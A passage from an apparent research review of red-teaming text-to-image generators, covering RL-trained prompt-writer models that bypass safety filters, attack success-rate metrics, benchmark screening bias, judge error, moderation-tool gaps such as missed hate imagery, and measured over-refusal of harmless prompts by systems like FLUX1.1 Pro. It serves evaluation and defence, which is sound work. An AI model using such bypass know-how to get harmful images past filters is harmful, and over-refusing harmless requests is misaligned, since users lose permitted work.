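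Setting aside 100 of the 500 seeds in each category before training would have shown whether the model works on seeds it wasn't trained on. Gemini wrote all 500, however, so the held-out seeds would still resemble the training seeds in style and subject. A stricter test would use seeds that people wrote, such as the prompts in *Adversarial Nibbler*.

The Stable Diffusion 2.1 test also used the generator that had provided feedback during training. The toxic bypass rates were 60.8 percent for nudity, 89.7 percent for violence and 84.6 percent for hate. These figures show how well a writer model can do against a generator it was trained against, with seeds it has already seen and judges whose scores it was trained to raise. A developer testing its own product may be in this position, since it can train the writer model against the product for as long as it likes, which an outside evaluator usually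 cannot do.

### The dataset's own contribution

The success rates don't show how much the Category Rewrite Dataset helped, because they come from writer models that were fine-tuned on two datasets and then trained with reinforcement learning. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time and measured the effect on nudity prompts, but they did not remove either dataset.

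The peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in June 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. In it, Wang and colleagues report the same nudity figures for the three services: 70, 47 and 30 percent. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, again cover only the terms of the reward.

A dataset that makes a model better at a task before reinforcement learning does not always make it better afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* gives many examples from models trained to solve reasoning problems. In some cases, a model that had improved through fine-tuning ended up substantially worse after reinforcement learning than one that had skipped fine-tuning. High scores after fine-tuning can reflect simple or uniform training data, and 2,000 prompts per category from a single language model could well be uniform.

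Two other measurements predicted the final result better in those experiments. One was the model's error on reasoning examples left out of the fine-tuning, and the other was the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. The second is higher for a model with many different approaches, even if most of them fail. This fits how GRPO works, since a group needs at least one prompt that does better than the rest. Test prompts don't have right answers as reasoning problems do, so these measurements may be less informative for a writer model.

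A direct test would compare four writer models: one with no fine-tuning, two fine-tuned on one dataset each, and one fine-tuned on both. Each would then go through the same reinforcement learning several times, because results can vary between runs. A fifth model, fine-tuned on paraphrases of the same seeds, would show whether the random pairing matters or whether any set of harmful prompts would work equally well.

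Wang and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could run this comparison. *RISE* promises to release its testing pipeline and its judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. It withholds the criteria for hate and suicide, the final prompts, the strategies behind them and the unsafe pictures.

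## 2025 to 2026: checking the prompts and reading the success rate

A prompt can describe something harmful and still produce an acceptable picture, as most of the CoPro prompts did. In 2025, two research teams built test sets and checked the prompts more closely. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* kept only prompts that had produced the intended harm. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected harmless prompts that safeguards tend to refuse. The percentages from such tests are easy to misread, and in January 2026 a team at Microsoft set out the conditions for comparing them.

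### How T2I-RiskyPrompt chose its prompts

The team behind *T2I-RiskyPrompt* studied the policies of seven image services and technology companies. From these it derived six categories of risk: pornography, violence, disturbing images, illegal activities, copyright infringement and politically sensitive images. It divided these into 14 subcategories and built the set in six steps:

1. **Collecting.** The team took prompts about pornography, violence and disturbing images from existing sets, including I2P. For copyright, GPT-4o wrote prompts from pictures of cartoon characters and company logos. For illegal activities, it listed things that such a picture might show, and the team combined them at random. This gave 12,251 prompts.
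2. **Polishing.** GPT-4o rewrote the prompts in a clearer, more uniform style. It refused to do this for pornography, so the team trained a smaller open model for that category.
3. **Removing near-duplicates.** The team dropped any prompt whose CLIP similarity to another exceeded 0.8.
4. **Labelling.** GPT-4o assigned the subcategories and people checked them. About one prompt in six received more than one label.
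5. **Testing.** Two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, each drew two pictures per prompt. People removed the prompts whose pictures lacked the intended content.
6. **Explaining.** People noted which visible elements made each remaining picture risky.

The final set has 6,432 prompts and 20,792 risky pictures, or about 3.2 of the four pictures for each prompt.

Polishing made the wording much more predictable. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, was 86 for the new set and between 1,891 and 3,143 for five earlier sets. Clearer prompts let a tester be more certain what the generator was supposed to draw. But polishing also replaces the wording of real users, as in the I2P prompts, with a language model's.

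The notes from the last step describe what the judge should look for in each picture, such as "drops running down the café window". A judge usually receives only the definition of a category, such as "rain". With the notes, a small model with 3 billion parameters recognised 91.8 percent of the risky pictures, compared with 71.0 percent with only the definitions. Q16 recognised 47.9 percent overall and only 10.5 percent of the explicit pornography.

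The paper calls these scores accuracy, but they appear to cover only risky pictures. One detector scored 0.1 percent on political figures, which would be almost impossible if many of the pictures had been safe. A judge that answered "yes" every time would therefore score 100 percent, and the scores do not measure how often the new judge raises false alarms.

### Eight generators, nine defences and five filters

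The main score in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* is the risk ratio, the share of prompts that succeed. Each generator produces two pictures per prompt, and the prompt counts as a success if the judge flags at least one of them. Across eight open generators, the average risk ratio ranged from 77.4 percent for PixArt-alpha to 92.3 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.

PixArt-alpha had a risk ratio of 20.8 percent for explicit pornography, but at least 82 percent for violence, disturbing images and politically sensitive images. The paper concludes that developers have concentrated on preventing pornography and neglected other risks.

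The nine defences all work inside the generator, and the team tested them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows five. UCE edits the model's weights directly, while AlignGuard, MACE and TRCE fine-tune the model. The last column gives a CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts and so shows how much a defence damages ordinary performance.

| Defence | Pornography | Violence | Match with prompts |
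|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 31.0 |
| Safety guidance | 87.4% | 17.9% | 30.0 |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 29.7 |
| AlignGuard | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.0 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 25.1 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 30.5 |

Safety guidance and AlignGuard prevented violent pictures equally well, but AlignGuard was far better at preventing pornographic ones. MACE nearly eliminated violent pictures, but its pictures also matched their prompts least well, so some of its success may come from a general loss of ability.

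The team then tested five filters on the same generator, whose average risk ratio without a filter was 79.0 percent:

| Filter | Average risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Word list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| Q16 | 51.0% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% |
| All four combined | 8.9% |

The paper concludes that risks are easier to detect in prompts than in pictures, but the test favoured the text filters. Polishing had made the subject of each prompt obvious from its wording, whereas most I2P prompts contain no toxic wording. The team had also compiled the word list from the test prompts, so the list would probably do worse on new ones. Existing attack methods still got some prompts past every filter, including the combined one.

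### The effect of keeping only prompts that worked

Screening prompts on one generator can make that generator look less safe than another. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts for pictures of rain and two generators, A and B. Half of the prompts produce rain 90 percent of the time on A and 10 percent of the time on B. The other half do the reverse, so both generators have a true success rate of 50 percent.

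The tester now tries each prompt once on A and keeps those that work. That leaves about 450 prompts that suit A and 50 that suit B. When the tester runs these 500 prompts again, the expected rates are:

A: (450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 500 = 82 percent

B: (450 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9) / 500 = 18 percent

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* screened its prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which had the highest and third-highest average risk ratios in the main test. A second experiment in the paper helps show whether screening caused those high ratios. The paper tested the new prompt set and five older sets on all eight generators, with one picture per prompt, and scored the pictures with the same two older classifiers. The table compares the new set with the average of the five older ones.

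| Generator | Five older sets | T2I-RiskyPrompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 69.0% | 20.4 |
| PixArt-alpha | 51.4% | 69.9% | 18.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 39.1% | 60.8% | 21.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (used for screening) | 46.1% | 78.5% | 32.4 |
| FLUX (used for screening) | 38.9% | 75.8% | 36.9 |
| CogView4 | 42.3% | 76.6% | 34.3 |
| HiDream | 41.9% | 76.5% | 34.6 |
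| Janus-Pro | 69.8% | 85.3% | 15.5 |

The rates for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which the team used for screening, rose by an average of 34.6 points. The rates for CogView4 and HiDream, two other recent generators that the team did not use for screening, rose by an average of 34.5 points. There is no sign, then, that screening favoured prompts that suit the first two generators in particular. But the new set raised the rates of all four recent generators much more than those of the three oldest. Screening may have favoured prompts that suit recent generators in general, or recent generators may follow polished prompts better.

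This matters for the paper's claim that more capable generators are riskier. On the older sets, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky pictures more often than any of those four recent generators, but on the new set it did so less often. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (*No Safe Dose*, 2026) provide separate support for the claim. They ran their own prompts on 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year.

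Researchers had already found the same problem in tests of language models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used one model to filter standard test sets to keep only the harder examples. Filtering with stronger models lowered every model's score and greatly changed the rankings on two of the sets. The filtering could also be unfair to models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

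The bias does not always appear. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used several language models to build a safety benchmark, then rebuilt it without the Llama models and again without the Gemma models. It found no significant bias against the families used. A version with none of the original prompts still ranked ten models in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order). *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, checks for such bias by comparing a model used to build the test with related models that were not used.

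Screened prompts can also become less effective as generators change. Six-CD kept only prompts that succeeded at least 80 percent of the time during screening. When *InGuard* ran Six-CD's sexual prompts on five newer generators, they succeeded between 11.2 and 55.3 percent of the time. *InGuard* built its own set by having a model describe real pictures, and did not select prompts by whether they worked. Those prompts succeeded between 30.5 and 76.9 percent of the time.

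### OVERT and the cost of caution

T2I-RiskyPrompt has no harmless prompts, so it cannot measure over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues measured this error as a rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / harmless prompts tested

Harmless prompts are useful for this only if they sound risky. If a service banned pictures of rain, "Children rehearse a rain dance in a dry gym" would be a good test, because it mentions rain but should not produce a picture of it.

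Cheng and colleagues took harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse from WildGuardMix, a set of machine-written requests for language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned them into image prompts for seven of nine categories. The available requests about violence and discrimination were unsuitable, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those two categories from instructions and a few examples.

Gemini also labelled each prompt harmless or harmful, and the team removed the harmful ones along with near-duplicates. The team then gave each remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon-7B, an open model that handles text and images, and kept the prompts that the model refused at least a set number of times, from one to eight depending on the category. This left 4,600 prompts.

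For the harmful counterpart, Gemini made small changes to a sample of 1,800 of these prompts so that each described something harmful. In the stand-in category, the rain dance in the gym might become a dance in a downpour. After screening, 1,785 prompts remained. Two of the researchers checked 200 of them and judged 4.5 percent harmless.

### The human check of 100 prompts per category

Gemini had both written and labelled the harmless prompts, and a model may label its own output too leniently. The same two researchers therefore labelled 100 prompts in each category, 900 in total. They agreed with Gemini on 746 of the 764 prompts it had labelled harmless, or 97.6 percent, and on at least 92.6 percent in every category.

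By the same counts, the researchers considered 112 of the 900 prompts harmful, and Gemini had passed 18 of them, or 16 percent. The samples for violence, discrimination and individual privacy contained no harmful prompts, so Gemini's perfect precision in those categories shows that it had written suitable prompts, but not that it could have recognised a harmful one.

The researchers checked the prompts before the selection with Chameleon, which could have raised the share of harmful prompts. Suppose 2.4 percent of the prompts were harmful at that point, and Chameleon was three times as likely to refuse those enough times. The final share would then be

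(0.024 × 3) / (0.024 × 3 + 0.976) ≈ 7 percent.

Checking the finished set of prompts would have settled this. The team did check the resulting pictures, using the votes of three models that process both images and text. On average, 5.4 to 10.8 percent of the harmless prompts led to a picture judged harmful, depending on the system tested.

Selecting prompts with Chameleon also makes over-refusal look more common than it is in everyday use, since the set contains only prompts that this one cautious model had already refused. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards prompts Chameleon refuses, but say it does not affect other generators. It may, because a generator that reacts to the same words as Chameleon would do worse on this set than one that reacts to different words.

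### The trade-off between two kinds of error

Cheng and colleagues tested four generators, one of them through two different services. The table gives the share of prompts each system refused.

| System | Harmless, all categories | Harmful, all categories | Harmless, violence | Harmful, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 15.0% | 53.5% |
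| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 34.0% | 69.0% |

FLUX1.1 Pro refused nearly all the harmful prompts about violence, but also 86.5 percent of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would have ranked it first in that category.

To compare over-refusal with safety, the team counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system either refused or drew a harmless picture. The rank correlation between over-refusal and safety was 0.898, so systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The team's plot has a point for each system in each of four broad groups of categories. Ranking only the five overall averages gives a correlation of 0.7.

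The trade-off between responding safely to harmful prompts and accepting harmless ones is strong, but it has exceptions. DALL·E 3 for developers gave safe responses to 67.4 percent of the harmful prompts, more than Imagen 3 (57.5 percent) and FLUX1.1 Pro (62.2 percent), yet it refused fewer harmless prompts than either. The team credits DALL·E 3's text filter, which uses a language model.

Pairing the prompts also exposed a fault in two image generators that separate sets could have hidden, as both refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones in the illegal activities category. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 percent of the harmless prompts and 58.4 percent of the harmful ones, while DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74.0 and 67.0 percent. Their filters may have reacted to particular words that appeared more openly in the harmless versions.

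Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the policy. Cheng and colleagues treat violence in a film or game as acceptable, but a company with many young users might not. They therefore designed their method to let developers change the instructions to Gemini and produce a set that fits another policy.

Another way to handle the trade-off is to hold one error rate constant, so that a detector can't improve its result simply by blocking more. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) compares detectors of unsafe prompts after setting each to block at most 15 of the same 300 harmless prompts, or 5 percent. At that setting, a text classifier caught between 10.9 and 45.7 percent of the unsafe prompts across eight collections.

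### Four scores for the same test

Suppose a service forbids pictures of rain and a tester sends it 100 prompts that ask for rain, once each. The filters block 40 requests. Of the 60 pictures the tester receives, 42 show rain. With the filters off, the generator would have drawn rain for 80 of the prompts.

| Score | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter pass rate | Prompts that no filter blocks | 60% |
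| Toxic bypass rate | Prompts that pass every filter and yield a picture judged harmful | 42% |
| Attack success rate | Prompts that count as having produced a harmful picture, under a stated rule | 42% with filters, 80% without |
| Success within *k* attempts | Prompts for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds | Depends on *k* |

A tester could also divide the 42 rainy pictures by the 60 received and report 70 percent. All these figures are correct, but they measure different things. A high filter pass rate may mean only that the prompts were too vague to produce rain.

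The number of pictures per prompt adds another choice. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines two rates for *N* prompts with *K* pictures each. Let *b*ᵢₖ be 1 if the judge flags picture *k* for prompt *i*, and 0 if not. Then

share of pictures flagged = (1/*NK*) Σᵢ Σₖ *b*ᵢₖ

share of prompts with any picture flagged = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₖ *b*ᵢₖ

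The second rate can never be lower than the first, and it is often much higher. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent.

A tester can also require repeated success. If all five attempts had to succeed, the same prompt would pass only 0.3⁵ of the time, or 0.24 percent. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that, for language models, the reported rate for the same attack can drop sharply as the required number of successful evaluations rises.

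### Why five attempts may not give 83 percent

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, but in practice some prompts nearly always work and others never do. The table shows four sets of prompts, each with an average success rate of 30 percent on one attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|
| 30 percent for every prompt | 83% |
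| Varies widely, following a Beta distribution | 53% |
| 60 percent for half of the prompts, zero for the rest | 49% |
| 100 percent for three in ten prompts, zero for the rest | 30% |

A Beta distribution describes how a probability varies from one prompt to the next. Its two parameters, α and β, give an average of α/(α + β). The example uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, which puts many prompts close to zero and some close to 100 percent. The chance that five attempts all fail is then

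(0.7/1) × (1.7/2) × (2.7/3) × (3.7/4) × (4.7/5) ≈ 0.47.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this distribution to predict the results of many attempts from a smaller test. Using 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the results of 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

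They also found that one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but better within 15. To see how this can happen, suppose method A always works on 30 percent of prompts and never on the rest, while method B has a 10 percent chance of working on each attempt at any prompt. A's success rate stays at 30 percent however many attempts are allowed, while B's rises from 10 percent on the first attempt to 41 percent within five.

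Attempts on the same prompt can also depend on each other. A prompt filter may return the same result for identical text every time, so a blocked prompt stays blocked. A generator that starts from the same random seed will produce the same image again. A service might restrict a user after several refusals. A tester who revises the prompt after each failure may succeed more often.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless pictures and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five harmless pictures 23 percent of the time. This helps explain the false alarms on ordinary captions in *ART*, which allowed five pictures.

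### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate. The tester uses the share of sampled prompts that succeeded to estimate something more general, such as how likely a certain kind of request is to produce a forbidden result. They argue that two rates can support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if they meet two conditions.

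The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means the two rates must measure quantities worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of attacks on a language model. The 89 percent success rate came from the best of 392 answers per prompt, while the 31 percent rate came from a single answer. A prompt with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

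To avoid such mismatches, they recommend that testers state in advance what counts as success, which range of harmful requests the prompts represent, and the conditions of the test, such as what the attacker knows and can do. They also recommend that testers explain how they combine repeated attempts into one score. These definitions were often ambiguous in the published work the team reviewed.

The other condition, measurement validity, is that the test measures what the tester says it measures. A test can fail this condition because of its prompts. One published set included ten prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

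It can also fail because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful results that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless results that it flags by mistake. The expected score is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. Yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76 percent and an FPR of 16 percent on one system, but 90 and 30 percent on the other. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough. If the tester knows both error rates for each system, the formula can be turned around:

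α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the system that scored 60 percent, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50 percent. The team recommends reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. This would be especially useful for *GenBreak*, which trained its writer models on scores from the same judges it used for testing.

These conditions apply to comparisons. A tester who only wants to find faults doesn't need a valid rate, because a single prompt that produces a forbidden picture is enough to show a fault.

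### One generator, two very different rates

T2I-RiskyPrompt and the benchmark by Lee and colleagues both tested Janus-Pro, an open model that can read and draw pictures. Its success rates were 88.8 and 64.1 percent, but almost everything else about the two tests differed:

| | T2I-RiskyPrompt | UniSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Polished, and kept if they worked on other generators | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and screened by experts |
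| Judge | One model, told which element to look for | Average verdict of three models |
| Threshold | The picture contains that element | The judge sees at least a moderate risk |
| Scoring | Success if either of two pictures counts | Average of the judges' verdicts on the response |

The comparison lacks conceptual coherence because one success rate covers two attempts with prompts that had already worked elsewhere. The prompts of Lee and colleagues, which place a harmful element in an otherwise ordinary scene, did not have to work elsewhere first.

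It is hard to say how much each difference contributes. If every prompt had the same chance of success and the two pictures were independent, an 88.8 percent success rate for at least one of the two pictures would mean 66.5 percent for each, and the extra picture would explain nearly the whole gap from 64.1 percent. That close match is probably a coincidence, because T2I-RiskyPrompt still measured 85.3 percent for Janus-Pro in the experiment with one picture per prompt, though with other judges and fewer categories.

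The two judges' validity is also hard to compare. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between their judges' average scores and human ratings, but a correlation does not give the error rates at the threshold, as with *GenBreak*. T2I-RiskyPrompt reports how many risky pictures its judge recognised, but not how many safe ones it flagged. These details matter because image checkers vary in accuracy. Leng and colleagues found that three of them agreed with human labels on 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 percent of the same 400 pictures.

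### Rankings within one study

One reply is that testers seldom need the exact rate. A developer may only want to know which of two versions is safer. If both are tested with the same prompts, judge and number of attempts, many errors will affect them equally.

Friedrich and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures and tested each version with the same 10,000 prompts. With no unsafe training pictures, 16.6 percent of the generated pictures were unsafe. The rate rose to 20.6 percent when 1.2 percent of the training pictures were unsafe, 25.5 percent at 5 percent, and 26.4 percent at 9.6 percent. Four classifiers gave quite different rates, from 9.2 to 19.3 percent for one version, but the pattern across versions held. The versions had the same design, so each classifier probably made similar mistakes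 on all of them.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found the same in a test of safeguards for models that read text and images. Four judges gave rates that differed by a factor of two to four, but all agreed on which of two conditions had the higher rate. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on the difference between the conditions and warns against comparing its rates with those from studies that used another judge.

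Rankings can still change when the systems differ more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which one judge gave two chatbots success rates of 24 and 40 percent, while another gave them 64 and 36 percent, so the choice of judge decided which chatbot looked safer. The choice of prompts can also change which system looks safer, as the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on old and new prompt sets show.

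Unclear answers also make results unstable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small language models on five sets of prompts. The rankings varied substantially between sets, and also depended on how they counted answers that were neither harmful nor a clear refusal. Such answers were common because small models often produce poor or irrelevant text.

Weak image generators pose the same problem. Suppose generator A draws 40 harmful and 60 safe pictures, while B draws 20 harmful, 20 safe and 60 that nobody can make out. If the unclear pictures count as safe, B has half as many failures as A. If they count as half a failure each, B has 50 and A has 40. A tester can avoid this choice by reporting the share of unclear pictures separately.

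## 2026: rewriting news captions to test moderation tools

Correcting a success rate for the judge's mistakes requires knowing how often the judge makes them. In October 2026, Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured this for three moderation tools, using images that five generators had produced from rewritten news captions. People rated 1,500 of the images, so the study shows how often the generators produced harmful images and how many of them each tool missed.

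### From captions to pictures

The captions came from Visual News, a collection of news photographs. The team used category transfer, with a language model rewriting the captions for five categories: sexual content, gore, hate speech, harmful stereotypes and self-harm. They gave the model a written instruction for each category and no exemplars, so the style and severity of the prompts depended on the instructions, whereas in FLIRT they depend largely on the exemplars. The team revised the instructions until they were satisfied with the output, but they report no test of how much the wording affected the results. Milder instructions would probably have produced fewer harmful pictures.

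Before choosing a writer model, the team gave the task to five open language models of similar size, which differed widely in how far they complied. The average score of their prompts on one toxicity classifier ranged from 0.1 to 63 percent, and the share of prompts containing a word from a public profanity list ranged from zero to 69 percent. But these measures mostly capture wording. One model's prompts scored only 4 percent on the first classifier but 74 percent on another, the highest of the five. The team compared the prompts only as text, so the bluntest model's prompts may not produce the most harmful pictures.

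Three of the image generators were standard open models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. The other two were community versions of older models, and these versions were advertised as able to draw sexual content. The team switched off all external filters. A filtered service might have delivered far fewer harmful pictures, because most of the prompts contained profanity and even a simple word filter would have stopped many of them.

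### What the unaltered captions add

Each generator also drew pictures from the original captions. The human sample included 50 of these per generator, and 50 for each harm category. The pictures from original captions help show how much of the harm came from the rewriting, since a generator might add violence to ordinary news scenes by itself, or the raters might be quick to see harm. The rewriting accounts for nearly all of the sexual pictures. People judged 47.6 percent of the pictures from captions rewritten for that category to be sexual, compared with 0.8 percent of those from unaltered captions.

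The unaltered captions can also be used to find a tool's false alarms, since almost anything it flags in those pictures is a mistake. They are a weaker control for quality, because the rewriting changed the tone and vocabulary as well as adding harm. Captions rewritten by the same model without adding harm would separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the new wording.

The team also tested whether harmful pictures look less realistic than safe ones. Raters found 63.3 percent of safe pictures from FLUX.1-dev, the most realistic generator, clearly realistic, but only 30.9 percent of its harmful ones. The differences for the other four generators were small enough to be due to chance. The paper concludes that harmful prompts do not severely reduce realism, which is hard to reconcile with FLUX.1-dev's drop of about half. An automated quality score rose for FLUX.1-dev in every harmful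 category, but across all the pictures that score had almost no correlation with human realism ratings.

Another test used detectors that estimate whether AI made a picture. One detector's average score fell from 87.6 percent on safe pictures to 79.9 percent on the most extreme ones. After it was trained further on pictures from social media, including explicit ones, its average score instead rose with severity, from 81.4 to 97.3 percent. Because every picture in the test was artificial, this rise may not mean the detector improved. It may have learned to associate explicit content with AI, in which case it would also flag real explicit photographs as artificial.

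### What people saw

The raters cast 6,000 votes. They rated each kind of harm as absent, mild, moderate or extreme, considering how graphic the picture was and whether it seemed intended to show or promote the harm. The team averaged the votes and counted mild or above as harmful. The last column gives the raters' agreement as Fleiss' kappa.

| Category | Unaltered captions | Rewritten captions | Rewritten, without "mild" | Agreement |
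|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.4% | 89.2% | 85.2% | 0.85 |
| Sexual content | 0.8% | 47.6% | 38.4% | 0.85 |
| Hate speech | 2.0% | 46.0% | 27.6% | 0.61 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 3.2% | 43.6% | 32.0% | 0.62 |
| Self-harm | 0.0% | 34.5% | 22.9% | 0.80 |

A picture is "mild" if seeing the harm takes some interpretation. Leaving out the mild pictures lowers the rate for gore by only 4 points but the rate for hate speech by more than 18. Sexual content and hate speech look equally common under the team's rule, but sexual content leads by almost 11 points when mild pictures are left out.

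Many pictures were harmful in a way the prompt had not asked for. Self-harm prompts led to violent pictures 71.9 percent of the time, about twice as often as they led to pictures that raters recognised as self-harm. Stereotype prompts led to hateful pictures 34.1 percent of the time, but hate prompts led to stereotyped pictures only 6.4 percent of the time. A tester who counts only the intended category will report less harm than one who counts harm in any category.

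The differences between generators are less certain, because each figure comes from 50 pictures. FLUX.1-dev, a standard model, produced sexual content most often (66 percent), although the paper describes the community models as particularly prone to it. The community models' rates were 54 and 50 percent, higher than those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (36 percent) and XL (32 percent). Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced more harmful pictures than the older XL in all five categories, which fits the rise over time that Friedrich and colleagues found.

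### Eight raters from one culture

Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that explicit content is unambiguous enough for a panel whose members all have a Greek background. The panel's high agreement on gore and sexual content supports this, but raters with the same background can also agree because they overlook the same things.

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The raters assessed 1,000 pictures together with their prompts, and overall agreement was only 0.24. The two studies' agreement figures are not directly comparable, because the larger study used a five-point scale and favoured pictures that trained raters had already disagreed about.

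Its results by category are more useful. The team simulated small panels drawn from one group and compared their verdicts with those of everyone else. For bias, a category that included hate, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters would each have flagged 24 to 28 pictures that the other raters would have passed. Differences over sexual and violent pictures were generally smaller, and *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) also found less disagreement about them than about bias. A different panel would therefore probably agree with most of the Greek raters' verdicts on gore and sexual content, but might well change the 46 percent figure for hate speech.

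Harms outside the five categories would not appear in the results. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India to collect more than 26,000 examples of failures by image generators. Some participants in Nigeria considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because they associated cats with witchcraft. Many people in these regions also mix English with local languages. The caption study used only English prompts, so it did not test how the generators or the moderation tools would handle mixed-language prompts.

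### What three moderation tools caught

The team ran the rated pictures through OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and Google's open model ShieldGemma. Each tool flagged the pictures to which it gave a harm score above 0.5. In the table, the first figure is precision, the share of flagged pictures that people also judged harmful. The second is recall, the share of harmful pictures that the tool flagged.

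| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Violence and gore | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
| Hate speech | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |
| Self-harm | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |

OpenAI's tool was almost always right when it flagged a picture as sexual, but it missed about 70 percent of the sexual pictures. About 183 of the 1,500 pictures were sexual. The tool missed some 127 of them and raised about one false alarm, so it still agreed with people on 91 percent of all the pictures. A tool that never flagged anything would have agreed on 88 percent. Leng and colleagues chose the same tool for its high agreement rate, which by itself does not show how many harmful pictures it missed.

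Much of this problem comes from the cutoff. The OpenAI tool ranked pictures well for sexual content, with an AUC of 0.92, and for self-harm, with 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. A lower cutoff would catch many more pictures in both categories but also raise more false alarms. For hate speech the AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing, so no cutoff would help.

The tool fails on hate speech because it does not check pictures for it. OpenAI states in its developer guide that the hate categories cover only text and that a picture submitted alone scores 0 in them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the tool's highest score in any category rather than its hate scores, so the 4.3 percent consists of hateful pictures that the tool flagged for some other reason. A service that relies on this tool alone has almost no protection against hateful pictures. The accuracy figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26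 Information for developers* (2026) also cover only text, so customers must measure the tool's accuracy on pictures themselves.

Rekognition's results for hate speech have a similar explanation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the tool detects hate symbols, a narrower category than hate speech. A list of labels AWS published in 2020 has three kinds of symbol: Nazi, white supremacist and extremist. A tool that detects only a few symbols will seldom be wrong when it finds one, but will miss hatred expressed in any other way.

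Rekognition's perfect precision for hate speech is also less certain than it looks. The paper's 95 percent confidence interval of 100 to 100 percent comes from repeatedly resampling the same pictures, which cannot produce an error that the sample does not contain. The published figures imply that Rekognition flagged only about 16 pictures, and 16 correct flags out of 16 are compatible with a true precision of about 80 percent.

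ShieldGemma's results are the hardest to explain. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google reports 87.6 percent precision and 89.7 percent recall on sexual pictures from its own test, compared with 10.0 and 20.1 percent here. Part of the gap in precision could come from how common such pictures were in each test. If π is the share of harmful pictures, TPR the tool's recall and FPR its false alarm rate, then

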